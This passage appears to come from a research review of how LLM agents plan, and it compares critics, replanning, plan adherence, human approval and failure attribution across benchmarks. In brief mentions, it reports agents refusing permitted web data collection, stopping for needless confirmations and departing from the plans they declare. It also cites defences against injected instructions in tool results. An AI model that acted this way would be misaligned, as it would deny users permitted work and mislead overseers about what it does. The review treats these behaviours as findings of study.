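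A second experiment comes closer to ordinary conditions. Six open models revised either whole plans or their next one to three actions. Each model criticised its own work or received criticism from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not shown reference answers. Some prompts listed the benchmark's six types of error, and others asked only for a general review. The table shows the average change in correct answers across the six models, in percentage points.

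| Critic | Error list in the prompt | Whole plans | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | +21.7 | −5.0 |
| The model itself | No | +3.4 | −7.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | +30.8 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | +14.8 | +3.7 |

Reflection helped with whole plans, but self-criticism made the choice of next actions worse in 10 of 12 comparisons. The smallest InternVL model's score fell from 60.0% to 43.3%. According to the benchmark paper, these choices are short and already take earlier results into account, so further reflection tends to replace a good action with an invented alternative. A harness that makes the agent reconsider every step could therefore make it perform worse.

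For whole plans, much of the benefit came from the error list, which is an instruction. The list also matched the judge's marking scheme, so it may have helped models meet that standard as much as it helped them plan well. The stronger critic added more, which supports the model view. A second look without the list or a stronger model added about three points. In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' tests with formal rules, critics and reflective memory did not help.

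*PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues) gives a more favourable picture of review without a stronger critic. Its agent writes a plan, then uses examples of past successes and failures to check it for the three kinds of planning error described earlier. The agent revises any plan that seems to contain one of these errors. If the work stalls later, it writes and reviews a new plan.

The researchers tested *PreFlect* on the 165 validation questions of GAIA, which require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. With GPT-4.1, the basic agent answered 46.1% correctly, two established methods of self-reflection each reached 49.7%, and *PreFlect* reached 58.2%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, *PreFlect* raised the score from 50.3% to 59.4%. Switching the basic agent from GPT-4.1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro gained four points, while adding *PreFlect* to GPT-4.1 gained 12 and raised the cost by 18%. Switching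 to a much stronger model might well have gained more than adding *PreFlect*.

Only part of this gain concerns the first plan. When GPT-4.1 could not replan during the run, it scored 51.5%, answering nine more questions correctly than the basic agent. Without the list of errors, it scored 50.3%. These smaller differences are uncertain because the agent had only one attempt at each question.

The reviewer also found a serious error in 74% of the plans it examined. The basic agent answered nearly half of the questions, so some of those plans might have worked anyway. Unnecessary revisions do little harm on research questions, but they would be more of a problem if every objection stopped the work until a person responded.

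### Looking before planning

A plan written before the agent has looked at anything must contain guesses, no matter how many critics review it. For example, the agent has to guess whether the second machine has room for the backup. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, every model became less accurate when it had to predict two actions instead of one, and less accurate again with three, even when it was given earlier results.

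One answer is to let the agent inspect its surroundings before it commits to anything. The openJiuwen team at Huawei did this for an agent that operates desktop programs, described in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026). The harness first records the installed software, the open windows and the files on the desktop. A preliminary agent, instructed to change nothing, then reads the request, loads guidance on the relevant programs and inspects the files and settings that the request mentions. It can end the task as impossible if it gives its findings and a reason. Otherwise, it passes a briefing to the main agent.

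The team made this stage compulsory because an agent won't look up information if it doesn't know it lacks it. The stage also guards against a subtler error, which is quoting a rule without the condition that limits it. For example, "do not edit the image with other programs" may apply only to tasks that the user wants done in the image editor. If the preliminary agent quotes the rule without that condition, the harness replaces the quotation with the full paragraph from the guidance.

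With Claude Opus 5, the complete system scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of 361 desktop tasks. Anthropic's own agent scored 83.4% with the same model. Inspection accounts for only some of the ten-point gain, because the harness also managed the agent's memory and reported the result of every action.

To measure that part, the team removed the inspection stage on 50 tasks, and the number solved fell from 50 to 47. Without the stage, the agent still recognised all 14 impossible tasks, but it wrongly gave up on a feasible one, which was to convert a photograph. In the other two failures, it missed a convention that the guidance would have given, for example that "the current directory" meant the open terminal's directory.

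Those two failures look more like missing instructions than a lack of inspection. Each version ran only once, and the team warns that differences of one or two tasks can be due to chance. Only an instruction stops the stage's shell from changing files, and the harness checks that a verdict of "impossible" comes with evidence but not that the evidence is right.

Another answer is to revise the plan as results arrive. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with fixed plans on 158 website tasks. In the fixed version, a planner model wrote a plan from the request and a screenshot of the first page, and an executor model then carried it out. In the other version, a single agent wrote a new plan at every step.

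In five runs per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash and plans written as numbered lists, agents that replanned solved 9.5% of the tasks at least once, while agents with fixed plans solved 5.7%. But the agents with fixed plans were more consistent. On the tasks they solved at least once, they succeeded in 53% of runs, compared with 39% for agents that replanned. Multiplying the two measures gives overall success rates of 3.7% for replanning and 3.0% for fixed plans. Agents that replanned often got stuck in loops, lost track of their progress or marked a sub-task as done too early.

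The tasks were ones that agents without a planning stage had failed in all 25 attempts. With planning, at least one arrangement solved 45 of them, and Zambrano and colleagues credit planning with making these tasks achievable. Luck may explain some of this, because they made nearly 200 new attempts at each task. An agent with a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 60% chance of failing 25 times in a row, but about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 195 attempts.

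Luck probably doesn't explain the whole result. With a 2% chance of success per run, an agent that solved a task at all would usually do so only once in five runs, for a consistency of just over 20%. Measured consistency ranged from 30% to 85%, so the plans probably helped on some tasks.

### Plans on paper and in practice

The same study tested whether a plan's format matters by having planners write numbered lists, checklists of requirements, pseudocode (a rough outline in the style of a program) or short narratives. No format was best for every model. With each of the three planners, Qwen 2.5-VL completed about four more tasks when it followed checklists instead of numbered lists, while GPT-4.1 mini did worse with checklists. A developer may gain a little by trying several formats.

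A plan's format and quality matter less if the agent doesn't follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own plans as text and let them work in an ordinary loop. The agents completed all the steps in order, with extra actions allowed in between, in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the test.

Agents followed longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, they kept to plans of four or five steps in 37% to 50% of runs, but to plans of six or seven steps in only 5% to 21%. These figures are rough because the program that checked the runs had low agreement with two human annotators (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34). The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more (0.35), so even people find it hard to tell whether an agent has kept to its plan. Departing from a plan can also be sensible if a step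 turns out to be unnecessary.

Oota and colleagues then had the software work through the plan instead of leaving the model to follow it. The table shows DeepSeek-V4's success in ALFWorld.

| Arrangement | Success |
|---|---|
| No written plan | 44% |
| Plan supplied as text | 48% |
| Software runs a fixed plan | 56% |
| Software runs one step, then the model updates the plan | 63% |
| Software hands out sub-goals to separate workers | 84% |
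| Software runs several plans and a judge picks the best run | 92% |

This is some of the best evidence for the third view, because the same model went from 48% to 84% when the harness enforced a structure. The 84% figure is less relevant to agents that take irreversible actions, such as deleting files, because they can't try an action three ways and keep the best result. The gains were also smaller on the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, where DeepSeek-V4 solved 38% without a plan, 36% with a plan as text, and 44% with the best structure.

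The best structure varied by model and task, and the models were not good at choosing it. DeepSeek-V4 succeeded on 72% of ALFWorld tasks when it picked a structure for each one, but it could have reached 92% by always using the last structure in the table.

The study also casts doubt on plan review by LLMs. Gemma-4-26B rated the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, but its ratings barely correlated with success (0.18 at most). When DeepSeek-V4 received its plans as text, they scored 2.84 on average and it succeeded 48% of the time, while the plans in the most successful arrangement scored only 2.53. Many of the average ratings were close to the maximum, which left little variation to detect, and a stronger judge might do better. Even so, a high rating from a model is not the same as a validator's approval.

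### Approval by a person

A person who reviews the plan can compare its goal with what they meant, which a validator can't do. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using agents for everyday tasks, an LLM drafts a plan in numbered steps, and the user can rewrite steps, add new ones or split a step that contains too much. The agent then turns each main step into a single action, so approving the steps gives the user fairly precise control over what the agent does.

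*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for formal planning problems. The user chooses the step where the plan goes wrong and gives feedback, and the model rewrites the plan from there. Another version adds a plain-language explanation of the plan to test whether this increases trust. But trust is useful only if the plan is sound, and a fluent explanation can make a flawed plan more convincing. How much people trust a plan is therefore weak evidence of how often they would notice a wrong goal.

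The information in a plan is likely to matter as much as the chance to review it. An operator who knows the seven-year rule could easily approve "delete the oldest large files until 100 GB are free" but would probably object to "delete the transaction records from six years ago". The agent can write the second plan only if it has already looked at the files, so approval works best after an inspection stage.

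Approval also takes time, which is why Kambhampati and colleagues ask people to clarify the problem once instead of reviewing every draft. A developer could require approval only for plans that delete data, spend money or contact other people. The harness would then have to keep the agent to the approved steps, or request approval again when the agent changes them. Otherwise the operator may approve a careful plan that the agent doesn't follow. Agents in Oota and colleagues' study often departed from their plans.

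## How often failures begin in the plan

Developers can try to improve an agent's plans by changing the model, the instructions or the harness. How much this helps depends on how many failures begin in the plan. Some researchers have found that agents fail mostly because they plan badly. Others have found that agents with good plans often fail anyway, or that many failures go away when the tools improve.

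### Planning errors in HORIZON

The evidence that planning causes failures comes largely from HORIZON, the set of tests that supplied many of the earlier examples. Wang and colleagues collected 3,132 runs on more than 700 tasks, and 1,995 of the runs failed. An LLM judge classified the causes of failure.

| Setting | Runs | Failed runs | Planning errors among the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 2,146 | 1,282 | 36.7% |
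| Websites | 767 | 582 | 74.9% |
| Robot arms | 135 | 78 | 94.9% |
| Databases | 84 | 53 | 79.3% |

Planning errors were the most common cause of failure for both models tested, at 64.9% for the GPT model and 46.5% for the Claude model. The GPT model also often lost earlier information because of memory limits (18.3% of failures), which rarely happened with the Claude model (2.2%). The Claude model had more trouble with its environment (32.5%), such as failing to detect that a command hadn't worked.

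The paper is inconsistent about which models these were. The main text and experiment description name GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, but one chart caption attributes the same results to GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer pair is more likely, because Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to choose many of the starting tasks. Both pairs are well behind current models, which may fail for a different mix of reasons.

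The percentages are also slightly inconsistent. Combining the four settings puts planning errors in about 51% of all failures, but combining the two models puts them in about 57%, a difference of more than 100 runs.

The choice of tasks probably raised the share of failures that began in planning. For websites and shell commands, Wang and colleagues started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run, then lengthened them by adding steps or joining several tasks. When an agent can already do each part, its failures are more likely to come from organising the parts. Many everyday tasks are hard because one step is hard, and a sample of those would probably produce fewer planning errors.

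The robot tests come closest to measuring planning failures in the strict sense, because the agent planned everything in advance. But the agent had few possible actions and was given the position of every object, so it could get little wrong except the plan.

In the other settings, the label also covers errors made after the first tool call. In one of the paper's examples, a web agent has to show all the customers of an online shop. It correctly opens the customer section and then the full list, but clicks "Export" instead of displaying the list. The paper counts that third click as the planning error.

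### Counts from other agents

Lu and colleagues tested three agent frameworks, TaskWeaver, MetaGPT and AutoGen, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The 34 tasks involved collecting data from websites, analysing data or handling files. Of the 204 runs, 104 failed. They sorted these failures into three phases, planning, execution and response generation, and divided those phases into 19 specific causes.

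In the paper's example of the most common planning failure, a user asks the agent to check whether some data have a linear relationship. The plan itself is flawed because the planner adds a step asking the user to confirm linear analysis, which the request already specified. The work then stops until the user replies.

Other failures are harder to classify. An agent that keeps repeating a failed sub-task until it runs out of rounds could count as a planning failure, because it didn't learn from its mistake, or as a response failure, because Lu and colleagues put "maximum rounds exceeded" in the response phase.

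GPT-4o failed 56 times and the smaller GPT-4o mini failed 48 times. The difference could be due to chance, but the logs contain a possible explanation. GPT-4o sometimes wrote a valid plan and then stopped, either to ask for unnecessary confirmation or because it refused to collect data from a website, and a count of bad plans would miss these failures.

The final result also depended on much more than the first plan. TaskWeaver solved no tasks in its first two rounds, and most of its successes came between the third and tenth, so its agents had several chances to improve the plan or make it worse.

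*TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, analysed a much larger collection of around 10,000 runs by seven models, ranging from a small Qwen model to GPT-5.4 Mini, on four benchmarks. Some patterns of failure recurred across model families and benchmarks. The paper divides failures into action–plan failures, failures to monitor progress and failures to evaluate the outcome. Because the first category combines planning with action, its size cannot show whether planning or action was the bigger problem.

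### Swapping the planner

If one model writes the plan and another carries it out, researchers can replace either model and measure how much the success rate changes. This method doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about what caused a failure.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PEAR*, did this with 84 tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work. They mainly studied attacks on agents, but they also tested ordinary tasks without an attack, running each pairing of models five times.

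In *IPIGUARD*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a defence against malicious instructions hidden in tool results. Before its first tool call, their agent writes a graph of all the calls it expects to need, leaving blanks for values it will learn later. The researchers also tried different planners and executors on 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Dong and colleagues had adapted.

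The table shows the share of tasks completed when a weaker model replaced a stronger one in either role.

| Stronger and weaker model | Stronger in both roles | Weaker planner | Weaker executor | Weaker in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano (Dong and colleagues) | 70.2% | 48.7% | 71.8% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash (Dong and colleagues) | 64.4% | 33.8% | 40.8% | 29.6% |
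| DeepSeek-R1 and V3 (Dong and colleagues) | 79.0% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B (An and colleagues) | 75.3% | 58.8% | 51.6% | 35.1% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that a weak planner does more damage than a weak executor. Their GPT and Gemini results support this. Using GPT-5-nano lowered the score by about 21 points when it was the planner, but not when it was the executor. With the DeepSeek models, the differences were too small to show which role matters more.

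In the results from An and colleagues, by contrast, the executor mattered more. Using Qwen as the planner lowered performance by about 17 points, while using it as the executor lowered performance by about 24. Both studies show that a better planner can help a good deal, but they disagree on whether planning matters more than execution.

Swapping models can affect the format of a plan and how well the planner and executor work together, as well as the quality of the plan's ideas. Both systems require the planner to write in a strict data format, which a small model may get wrong. When GPT-5-nano wrote the plans, results were better with GPT-5-nano as the executor than with the stronger GPT-5-mini.

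The planner in *PEAR* does more than write the first plan. It can read the environment beforehand and replan as results arrive. In another experiment, Dong and colleagues allowed more rounds and removed the agents' memory of earlier steps in the same task. With GPT-5 planning for GPT-5-mini, success fell from 85.2% to 69.5%, then rose to 86.6% when they restored only the planner's memory. A first plan has no earlier steps to remember, so the part of the planner's contribution that depends on memory must come later in the run.

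The design by An and colleagues comes closer to testing the first plan. Once their agent has written its graph, it can add calls that only read information, but not calls that change anything. GPT-4o-mini solved 67 of the 97 tasks with these extra reads allowed and 50 with them turned off.

In one case, a user asks the agent to find the Slack channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and reply there. The agent plans to list the channels, read one and send the reply. Once it has the list, it adds calls to read the other three channels. Its first plan was too narrow, and extra reading could fix that, but would be less likely to help if the agent had misunderstood what the user wanted.

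### Good plans and failed tasks

Another way to test how much planning matters is to give an agent a good plan and see whether it still fails. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) did this with 104 tasks on live websites. Experts had already marked the essential stages of each task. GPT-5-nano turned these stages into short plans, which the researchers checked and corrected by hand.

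Each plan had about three steps, such as going to the page for buying electronic gift cards. The agent still had to choose the links, buttons and text fields. Even with these plans, GPT-5-nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%.

Many of the errors were basic. About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page. When it tried to go straight to a web address, the address was invalid about a third of the time. It also repeated actions that had already failed.

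These results put a limit on how much better plans could have helped. If s is an agent's success rate with its own plans and f is its success rate with good plans, the share of its failures that good plans would remove is

(f − s) / (1 − s)

For GPT-5-nano, f is 0.364. The formula gives its highest value when s is 0, meaning the agent fails every task with its own plans. Good plans would therefore remove at most 36.4% of the failures, and less if the agent could solve any of the tasks with its own plans. This limit assumes that the supplied plans were about as good as plans at that level of detail can be.

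Planning still made some difference. When GPT-5-nano wrote its own plans in ordinary language, it left out only 4.2% of the steps in the human plans, but 29.4% of its steps matched nothing in them. The human plans worked better and took seven actions per task, compared with about 12 for GPT-5-nano's plans. Plans written in a formal planning language came close to the human ones.

Aghzal and colleagues tested only small, inexpensive models that read the pages as text, and GPT-5-nano judged every model's success, including its own. The results show that execution can be the main obstacle for small web agents. Stronger models would probably make fewer basic mistakes, so the results may not apply to the best current agents.

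Aghzal and colleagues also use "planning" more narrowly than HORIZON does. If an agent has the right three-step plan but clicks the wrong button, they call this an execution error. In HORIZON, Wang and colleagues' definition of a planning error includes wrong individual actions, so the same click could count as a planning error.

### Changing only the environment

*Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) kept the models and prompts the same and changed how the agents' tools responded. It studied 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 on tasks involving airline bookings, retail orders, files, customer records and medical records.

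Some of the problems were easy to fix. A medical tool returned only part of a patient's record by default, and agents often didn't realise there was more. The researchers made the tool report how many entries existed and how many the agent had seen. They also made the airline tools mark which bookings the rules allowed the agent to change, and block changes that broke the rules. In the retail tasks, a request for a customer's profile now also returned their orders.

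These changes raised average success by 6.7 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the type of task. The gain was 11.8 points on the tasks used to design the changes and 7.0 points on tasks set aside for testing. The 7.0 figure is a better guide to how well the method would work elsewhere.

The table adds up GPT-4.1's failures on the 150 tasks that the researchers had studied.

| First thing to go wrong | Before the changes | After the changes |
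|---|---|---|
| Didn't find all the necessary information | 13 | 2 |
| Lost track of its place in the system | 3 | 1 |
| Made a mistake in processing a tool's results | 14 | 6 |
| Broke or misapplied a rule | 4 | 4 |
| Didn't follow the user's instructions | 7 | 11 |
| Ran out of turns or text | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 53 | 32 |

Failures to follow the user's instructions rose from 7 to 11, and from 13% to 34% of all failures, although neither the model nor the instructions had changed. Song and colleagues explain that fixing one kind of failure can reveal another that it had hidden. A published share therefore depends on what else is going wrong, and an agent with better tools may appear to have a worse problem with goals.

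The processing mistakes are good evidence that some failures have little to do with planning. When the researchers took an operation the model had got wrong, such as averaging a list of times, and gave it only the information needed, it consistently answered correctly. They concluded that the other text in the agent's context had distracted it.

The gains don't show that the original plans were sound, though. An agent that never planned to check for more medical records arguably had a bad plan, and the new message made up for it. When a customer's orders were returned along with the profile, the agent no longer had to plan a separate step to get them. Better tools can reduce planning failures as well as execution failures.

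*Aegis* has no category for planning, so it could not have found that planning was the main problem. The scheme from Bi and colleagues also covers control flow, such as stopping too early or repeating a step, but it has no planning category either. Both schemes would have to count a flawed plan under another category.

### When a run has more than one error

Both sides of the dispute can be right about the same agent. Suppose that an agent's plan is sound on 50 of 100 tasks and that it carries out its steps correctly on 40. If the two are independent, the tasks divide as follows:

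| | Steps carried out correctly | Steps carried out wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plan | 20 successes | 30 failures |
| Flawed plan | 20 failures | 30 failures |

The agent fails 80 times, and 50 of those failures (62.5%) involve a flawed plan. But correcting every plan would rescue only the 20 tasks where execution was right, or 25% of the failures. A researcher who labels failed runs could therefore report that most failures involve bad planning, while one who supplies good plans could report that the agent still fails on 60% of all tasks.

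The labelling rule affects the share of planning errors just as much. If the plan comes first and annotators choose the first error in each run, they will label 62.5% of the failures as planning errors, compared with 25% if they choose the last error.

If an agent executed its steps more reliably, correcting its plans would fix a larger share of its failures. Suppose the same agent carried out its steps correctly on 90 of 100 tasks instead of 40. It would fail 55 tasks, and correcting the plans would fix 45 of them, or 82%. Results from small web agents may therefore understate how much planning matters for agents that rarely click the wrong thing. But stronger models also write better plans, so planning could account for either a larger or a smaller share of their failures.

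Real runs can contain many more than two errors. In *TRAIL*, annotators found 841 errors in 148 runs, an average of 5.7 per run, so a single label for each run leaves most of them out.

### How reliable the labels are

An LLM judge assigned most of HORIZON's labels. The kappa of 0.61 mentioned earlier measures agreement between two experts who independently labelled 40 failed runs, about 2% of the total. If each run received one label, and the experts used each category about as often as the judge did, they would agree on roughly 35% of runs by chance. A kappa of 0.61 would then mean they gave the same label to about three runs in four.

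The judge's agreement with one human annotator was higher, at 0.84, so the judge could apply the categories much as that person did. Another expert might have chosen differently. With only 40 runs, both figures are also fairly uncertain.

Wang and colleagues allow a run to have several labels, but the published shares for each model add up to roughly 100%, so the judge seems to have given most runs only one. If a run had both a poor plan and a misread error message, whether it counted as a planning failure would then depend on which of the two the judge rated as more important.

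In Lu and colleagues' paper, three of the authors classified the failures. They agreed on the three phases at the start, reviewed the logs separately to find more specific causes, and then discussed the categories until they agreed. This process can correct careless mistakes, but the paper doesn't report how often the three disagreed before the discussion.

*Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) labels failures more cautiously. A program suggests a label for each failed run, based on the earliest main cause, and prepares the record for a person to check. The researchers don't treat the program's labels as final counts, and they have a category for runs whose records don't let them separate several possible causes.

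Even if annotators agreed perfectly on the type of each error, their labels would not show how many failures were present before the first tool call. For example, they could all label clicking "Export" a planning error when it was the agent's third action. The labels must also record when each error arose.

Even labels for the first error can place it too late. Song and colleagues divide each task into sub-tasks based on its tool calls and record the first sub-task that fails. If an agent's original plan leaves out a necessary search, the failure is recorded at the point where the search should have happened, even though the error was already in the plan.

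### How to measure the first plan

Directly counting the failures that begin in the plan would require a record of the agent's goal and plan before it calls any tool. Annotators could compare that record with the user's request, the system prompt and whatever else the agent had available. They shouldn't know whether the run succeeded, because people who know a run failed may look harder for a mistake in its plan. They should also label plans from successful runs, since agents can recover from bad plans.

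The count would separate errors from reasonable gaps. Planning to look up a file's location before editing it leaves a gap but isn't an error. An agent that assumes the location without checking may have made an error, even if the guess turns out to be right.

An agent's plan is difficult to record when it is hidden in the agent's reasoning. A developer can ask for a written plan, but Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from the plans they write. Asking for a plan may also change how the agent works, so the resulting count of planning failures might not apply to agents that start without writing one.

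To learn how many failures flawed plans caused, researchers need to correct the plans and run the tasks again, because counting the flawed plans isn't enough. *AgenTracer* (2025) defines a suitable operation, which it uses to find the source of a failure in a group of agents. The operation replaces one action in a failed run with a perfect one and simulates the rest of the run. If the run now succeeds, the failure depended on the original action.

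Researchers could do the same with the first plan by starting each task from the same state several times, sometimes with the agent's own plan and sometimes with a corrected one. They would need to repeat the runs with the agent's own plan because an agent that failed once might succeed on a second try by luck. If the agent succeeded 40% of the time with its own plans and 55% with corrected ones, the earlier formula would give (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25, so correcting the first plan would remove 25% of the failures.

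The corrected plan should use only information the agent could have had at the start. If an expert who has already explored the website writes it, the plan may include the location of a hidden menu. The agent would then do better partly because of this new information, and the result would exaggerate the harm done by its original plan.

*Error Trace Regression* proposes an approach that requires fewer resources and uses statistics to locate the step where a run went wrong. It compares each step with a reference set of healthy runs and estimates the probability that the run is heading for failure. This could help researchers decide which runs to examine, but a wrong goal may not look unusual. An agent that wrongly defines "churned users" as people who haven't logged in for 30 days can write nearly the same query as an agent at a company where that definition is correct.

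To separate goal errors from plan errors, researchers would need to make two corrections. In the churn example, they could first give the agent the company's definition of churn and let it write a new plan. If the agent then succeeded, that would suggest it had failed because it had the wrong goal. If it still failed, they could also give it a correct query plan, and success at that point would suggest that the agent had trouble planning as well.

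## Whether the model or the prompt explains more of the variation

A developer whose agent plans badly can switch to a better model or write a better prompt, and researchers disagree about which usually helps more. The most direct test is to run several models with several prompts on the same tasks and compare how much each change affects the results. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did this and found that the model mattered more. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, found that the information in the prompt mattered more. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the prompts in the Miro-Lopez-Feliu experiment changed only how the model reasoned, while Wiedmann's team changed which facts the model had.

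### Fifty tasks with hidden rules

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote 50 tasks, ten of them impossible, in five domains. Three domains are standard planning puzzles about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and delivering packages. The other two are new and involve assigning traffic to servers and placing patients in hospital beds. Each task has formal rules, but the models saw only an English description of the starting situation, the goal and what each action requires.

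The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. In the offline part of the experiment, they had to write a complete plan or declare the task impossible, and the validator VAL checked each plan against the hidden rules. Any failure here is therefore a planning failure in the strict sense. Each model worked with six prompting strategies:

- Direct prompting asks for the plan straight away.
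- Chain of thought asks the model to reason step by step, then write the plan.
- Plan-and-Solve asks for a sketch of four to ten subgoals first.
- Step-Back asks for a list of the constraints and other facts that always hold.
- Self-Refine has the model correct mechanical faults in its draft, such as unknown names, for up to three rounds.
- Tree of Thoughts has the model propose several ways to continue, score them and keep the best two at each stage.

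In the online part, the same models worked as agents and used tools to inspect or change the world. One architecture, ReAct, alternates a written thought with a single tool call. Another adds a memory of lessons from malformed calls, and a third adds a critic that reviews each action. The researchers collected 1,800 attempts across four models, nine arrangements and 50 tasks.

### Working out the averages

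The table shows the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved offline.

| Strategy | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Flash-Lite | Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 45.0 | 35.0 |
| Chain of thought | 27.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 | 47.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 17.5 | 75.0 | 22.5 | 65.0 | 45.0 |
| Step-Back | 20.0 | 57.5 | 20.0 | 57.5 | 38.8 |
| Self-Refine | 7.5 | 57.5 | 22.5 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
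| Tree of Thoughts | 17.5 | 42.5 | 15.0 | 35.0 | 27.5 |
| Average | 17.1 | 61.3 | 21.3 | 52.5 | 38.0 |

Each model's average is the mean of the six scores in its column. For GPT-4o, this is (57.5 + 77.5 + 75.0 + 57.5 + 57.5 + 42.5) / 6 ≈ 61.3. Each strategy's average is the mean of the four scores in its row, which for chain of thought is (27.5 + 77.5 + 22.5 + 62.5) / 4 = 47.5. The models' averages run from 17% to 61%, a range of 44 points, and the strategies' averages run from 28% to 48%, a range of 20 points.

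A range uses only the highest and lowest averages. Statisticians often prefer to divide up all the variation, a method that *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses to compare models with harnesses on medical tasks. Let y be one of the 24 success rates, ȳ the overall average, ȳₘ a model's average and ȳₚ a strategy's average. Then

Σ(y − ȳ)² = 6 Σ(ȳₘ − ȳ)² + 4 Σ(ȳₚ − ȳ)² + remainder

The variation in the table totals about 10,600. The model accounts for 8,813 of this (83%), the strategy for 1,089 (10%), and the remainder for 698 (7%). The remainder includes both chance and the effects of particular pairings, such as chain of thought helping GPT-4o but not Flash-Lite. These can't be separated when each setting has run only once.

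### What the plans got wrong

Of all failed plans, 89% broke a rule by including an action whose preconditions did not hold. Depending on the strategy, these made up between 46% and 64% of the plans for solvable tasks. Far fewer plans, between 2.5% and 9%, followed every rule but missed the goal. Because the goal was written down, the experiment provides little evidence about goal errors.

Every model did worse as an agent than when planning offline. The best result was 77.5% offline, for GPT-4o with chain of thought, and 40% online, for GPT-4o with ReAct. This is odd, because an agent could have fetched the whole task with four tool calls, written the same plan it would have written offline, and carried it out within the limit on calls. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan, which is risky when the first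 impossible action ends the attempt.

The agents' instructions advised them to query the current state when unsure, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions. Averages differed little across architectures, from 19% to 23%, but ranged from 5% to 37% across models.

No arrangement was good at recognising impossible tasks. The systems identified them as impossible in 32 of 360 attempts, and 13 of those 32 came from one puzzle in which the robot can never pick up a ball. The systems wrongly gave up in only one of 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks.

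Chain of thought used about three times as many tokens as direct prompting. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many and had the worst average. An online attempt cost 3.1 cents on average, compared with 0.7 cents for an offline one.

### Why no gain from prompting survived correction

Chain of thought raised GPT-4o's success by 20 points, but Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues report that no difference between strategies remained significant after their statistical correction. This is mostly because the number of tasks was small.

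With chain of thought, GPT-4o solved nine tasks that it had failed with direct prompting, and failed one that it had solved. If the prompt made no difference, each of these ten changes would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least this uneven would be

2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.02

That would normally count as significant, but the researchers made 20 such comparisons offline, enough that at least one could easily look significant by luck. The Holm correction therefore requires the strongest result to have a probability below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. Gaining ten tasks and losing none would pass, at about 0.002, but gaining nine and losing none would not, at about 0.004. A strategy therefore had to gain at least ten of the 40 tasks, or 25 percentage points, for the study to confirm that it worked.

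Prompting did have an effect in this study. Three of the four models improved by at least 15 points with chain of thought, and a 20-point gain would matter a great deal to most developers.

The study has other limits. The researchers deliberately chose models without reasoning training, because the prompting strategies were designed for such models, and all four are now old. They ran each setting once. Most importantly for this dispute, every strategy came with the same description of the task, so the experiment only tests advice about how to think. As the server example showed, the strongest case for instructions is that they can supply facts the model lacks, which this experiment didn't test.

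### Nineteen coding agents

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examines newer models using public test results. It analyses 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The agents combine 14 models with eight frameworks, each a harness with its own tools and prompts.

Mehtiyev and Assunção measured how often two agents either both solved a task or both failed it. Pairs that shared a model but not a framework agreed on 71% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 85% to 88% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 93% with Claude Opus 4.5. Pairs that shared a framework but not a model agreed on 47% to 88%. They conclude that the model is the main influence on which tasks an agent solves.

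The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because two agents with very different success rates cannot agree often. In the SWE-agent framework, Claude 3 Opus solved 15.1% of the tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 66.6%. With a gap of 51.5 points, they can agree on at most 48.5% of tasks. The two agents with Claude Opus 4.5 both solved about 79%, so they would agree on about two-thirds of tasks by chance alone. The agreement figures are therefore partly a result of including some very weak models in the sample.

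A popular claim that frameworks and prompts matter less as models improve comes from the same study. Switching from SWE-agent to another framework, OpenHands, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success by 19.4 points but Claude 4 Sonnet's by only 3.8. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap between frameworks was 0.9 points. SWE-agent's prompt has about 350 characters, while OpenHands' has 5,602 and includes a multi-phase workflow, so Mehtiyev and Assunção infer that stronger models depend less on detailed prompts.

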